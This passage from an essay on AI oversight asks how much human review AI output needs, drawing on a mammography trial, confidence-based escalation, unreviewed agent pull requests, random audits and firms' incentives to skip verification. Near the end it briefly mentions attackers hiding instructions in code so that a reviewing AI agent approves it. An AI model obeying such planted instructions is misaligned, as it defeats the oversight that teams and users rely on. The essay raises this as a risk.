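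Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

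The AI in this trial scored images and marked suspicious areas, but it was not an agent. It did not plan a task, use tools or decide which women to recall for more tests. It also did not create the work that people had to check, so the number of mammograms stayed the same. The trial does show that a good risk score can nearly halve the number of human checks without a measurable increase in missed faults. But a radiologist still read every examination, so the trial does not support releasing low-risk work unread.

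It also can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the readings, because the radiologists could see the AI's scores and its marks on the images. They often overruled the AI. It flagged about 1% of examinations as the riskiest, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women flagged unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. According to Hernström and colleagues, they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls.

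A risk score may also be weakest on the faults that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a screening system on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1% with the older version, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, down from 45.0%. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader.

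### Sending uncertain cases to people

If no separate system scores the work, a firm can use the model's own confidence to decide which cases a person should see. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested this on 1,218 prompts. The model answered 89 of them (7.3%) wrongly. Only 25 of these errors were among the 80% of answers it was most confident about, and none were among the top 35%.

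The last two columns of the table show how many errors would remain after people reviewed the least confident answers. One column is calculated for reviewers who catch every error, and the other for reviewers who catch 54%, as people did when they judged a web-browsing agent's answers.

| Answers sent to people | Error rate of the rest | Errors released per 1,000, perfect reviewers | Errors released per 1,000, reviewers catch 54% |
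|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 73 | 73 |
| Least confident 20% | 2.6% | 21 | 45 |
| Least confident 65% | 0% | 0 | 34 |
| All | | 0 | 34 |

If reviewers caught and corrected every error, reviewing a random 20% of answers would leave 58 errors per 1,000, nearly three times as many as reviewing the least confident 20%. Raising the share reviewed from 65% to 100% would add work without removing any more errors. However, the 0% error rate is probably too optimistic. The paper gives no margin of error for it, and a cut-off that happens to have no errors above it in one test may have some in the next.

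Confidence was less useful in a medical study. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to determine when a change in a cancer patient's drugs started a new line of treatment. The researchers then compared three ways of choosing which patients' records clinicians should review.

| How the researchers chose records | Share reviewed to reach a 5% error rate |
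|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest model confidence first | 62.2% |
| Evidence-calibrated selection, the paper's own method | 44.6% |

The model's confidence mostly reflected the length of a patient's treatment history, so it was a poor guide to which records contained errors. Even the best method required clinicians to review almost half of the records. If clinicians corrected every error in the records they reviewed, the random-review figure implies that about 28% of the records were initially wrong. When a model makes that many mistakes, escalation can reduce the human work, but a lot will remain.

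The share of cases that people review is a poor measure of safety by itself. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deciding when a company's agents are fit for use, points out that this share doesn't show what happens to the cases after escalation. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) therefore also reports the share of errors that go to review, the share of all cases released with an error, and the reviews wasted on correct work. In the 1,218-prompt test, sending the least confident 20% to people would catch 72% of the errors for review, and about three-quarters of the reviews would find nothing wrong.

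Both experiments tested single judgements, but an agent may become uncertain halfway through a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent keep estimating its chance of success and hand the task to a stronger model when the estimate falls too low. An agent could use the same approach to call in a person before it deletes something. The approach depends on accurate estimates, and the paper cites evidence that models' judgements of their own answers are informative but imperfectly calibrated.

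### Which agent changes go unreviewed

Software teams already review some kinds of agent work much less often than others. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined PRs from 2,860 GitHub projects with both human and agent contributors. Among projects that merged some PRs without review, 69% of the agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The share of human PRs without review was between 8% and 14% for every kind of change.

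The researchers suggest that projects choose what to review by perceived risk. This partly fits the cost rule, because a faulty test doesn't reach users directly, but it can let other faults through. Suppose a badly written test lowers the catch rate from 80% to 78% for the next 500 changes, of which 5% are faulty. On average, 0.5 more errors will escape (500 × 0.05 × 0.02), which costs $500 if each escaped error costs $1,000. A $10 check with even a 5% chance of finding and fixing that test would be worthwhile, because it would save $25 on average. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure defects, so it is unclear whether the unreviewed tests caused such losses.

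Across the whole sample, the share of merged agent PRs with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the share for human-written PRs, about 14%. At the company with the productivity target, human review became less common over a similar period, so software teams don't all follow the same trend.

The person who gives an agent its task also does much of the review of its work. In the average project, someone other than the author took part in reviewing 25% of agent pull requests, compared with 48% of human ones. The person who gave the instructions knows what the agent was supposed to do, which helps them spot a misreading. But if the instructions themselves were wrong, they are likely to miss the error, and a colleague would be a better reviewer.

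Some organisations are trying to set explicit rules for how much checking to do. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such framework for agents in drug development, based partly on interviews with 18 specialists. The framework requires more validation when an agent acts more independently, when its actions are harder to reverse or trace, and when it could harm patients. It rates an agent by everything its tools and passwords would let it do, not just by its assigned task. In the cost rule, irreversibility and harm to patients raise L, and poor traceability lowers d. The researchers applied the framework to four kinds of work, including choosing trial sites, but have not shown that it reduces errors or that different assessors would reach the same rating.

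### Random audits of the rest

If people check only the work that looks risky or uncertain, they will miss faults in the work that looks safe. A random audit can also find those faults. A team that finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen items can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate a sample that size would contain no faults only about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

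This assumes that the auditor finds every fault. If the auditor finds 54% of them, the same clean result shows only that the fault rate is below about 1.85% (1% / 0.54). Auditors should therefore spend longer on each item than ordinary reviewers do, which is practical because the sample is small.

The sample size an audit needs hardly depends on how much the agents produce. A sample of 300 items supports the same conclusion about the fault rate whether the agents produced 10,000 items or a million. Auditing is therefore one of the few human checks that don't take more work as output grows. But a fault rate just under 1% means almost 100 faults in 10,000 items and almost 10,000 in a million. Audits also do little to prevent severe failures that are too rare to show up in the sample. Limits on what an agent can delete or spend protect better against those.

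A team can combine audits with the cost rule. Suppose that each week its agents make 50 payment changes and 950 text fixes, and its reviewers have time for 60 checks. They could check every payment change and ten text fixes chosen at random. After 30 weeks they would have audited 300 text fixes, enough to test whether the 2% error rate the team assumed was about right.

### Why a firm may skip a check that would pay

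The cost rule gives a different result for a firm when others bear part of the loss. Suppose an error costs $2,000 in total, of which the firm that releases it pays $200 and its customers pay the rest. If the error rate is 5% and a $10 check catches 60% of errors, the check saves $60 on average, but only $6 of that goes to the firm. The firm will skip the check, even though it would leave the firm and its customers $50 better off overall.

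Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The work agents can do therefore grows faster than the work people can afford to check. They divide work into four zones.

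| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm gets the output immediately, while hidden faults build up and some of the harm falls on others. Competition pushes firms to release work unverified, because firms that verify have higher costs than those that don't. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, since both may miss the same errors. To correct the incentive to skip verification, they propose making firms liable for the harm their agents cause and investing public money in ways to verify AI's work.

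In the example, a firm liable for the full $2,000 would save $60 by paying for the check. But liability works only if the victims notice the harm and can prove where it came from. If they could do so for only one loss in ten, the firm would again expect to pay $200 per error and would skip the check. A firm that can't pay for a very large loss also has too little reason to prevent it.

The theory's weakest assumption is that verification will keep taking a lot of human time. A proof checker can verify some work with almost none, and the Swedish trial cut human readings by 44% with no measurable harm. Unreviewed agent PRs also fell, which shows that teams don't always drift towards less checking, though public projects face less commercial pressure than firms do. Catalini and colleagues didn't measure how much work falls into each zone, so their argument explains why releasing unverified work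 can be tempting but not how common it is.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should no longer have to review most software changes. He says agents can find defects, enforce a consistent style and explain changes to the team at lower cost than people can. He considers it a dead end for people to review all the code that agents write, because the reviewers either delay everything or approve changes that merely look right. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated software.

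Monperrus's economic argument follows from the cost rule. Suppose an agent's review costs almost nothing and lowers the share of faulty changes to 0.5%. If a person would catch half of the remaining faults and each escaped fault costs $1,000, human review saves an average of $2.50 per change but costs $10. Monperrus also cites Microsoft research that found human reviewers seldom catch deep logic errors.

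This argument is strong for cheap, reversible changes, but it depends on how many faults the agent misses, and Monperrus presents no new data on that. Much of his evidence is that agents now solve most of the problems in SWE-bench, which tests their ability to fix code rather than to find other agents' mistakes. Maintainers who examined patches that had passed the benchmark would have rejected about half of them. If the agent's review left 5% of changes faulty instead of 0.5%, human review would save $25 per change and be worth its cost.

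Monperrus accepts that a reviewing agent may miss the kinds of fault it tends to produce, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. This helps only as far as their mistakes differ, and the AI judges in Iyengar's test often accepted the same wrong answers. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code to make the reviewing agent approve it, and Monperrus acknowledges that this risk has no complete solution.

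Human review also has benefits that defect counts don't measure. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review. Many of the writers said that careful review is how developers come to understand a project, take responsibility for it and learn to review well. If agents do all the reviewing, a team may save time now but be slower to repair a serious fault later. Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations on request and that teams can learn by programming in pairs. Agarwal and colleagues treat the writers' claims as hypotheses, most of which remain untested.

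Whoever replaces human review also has to decide which changes are "high-risk". If an agent makes that decision and wrongly labels a change low-risk, nobody looks at it. Random audits would show how often ordinary faults get through this way, but would miss most of the rare, severe ones.

A trial like the Swedish one could settle much of the disagreement about routine changes. A company could randomly assign these changes to review by an agent alone or by an agent and a person, then compare the faults that appear over the following months. If human review cut the share of faulty changes from 2% to 1%, a trial with about 2,300 changes in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company with the productivity target averaged about 7,000 PRs a month.
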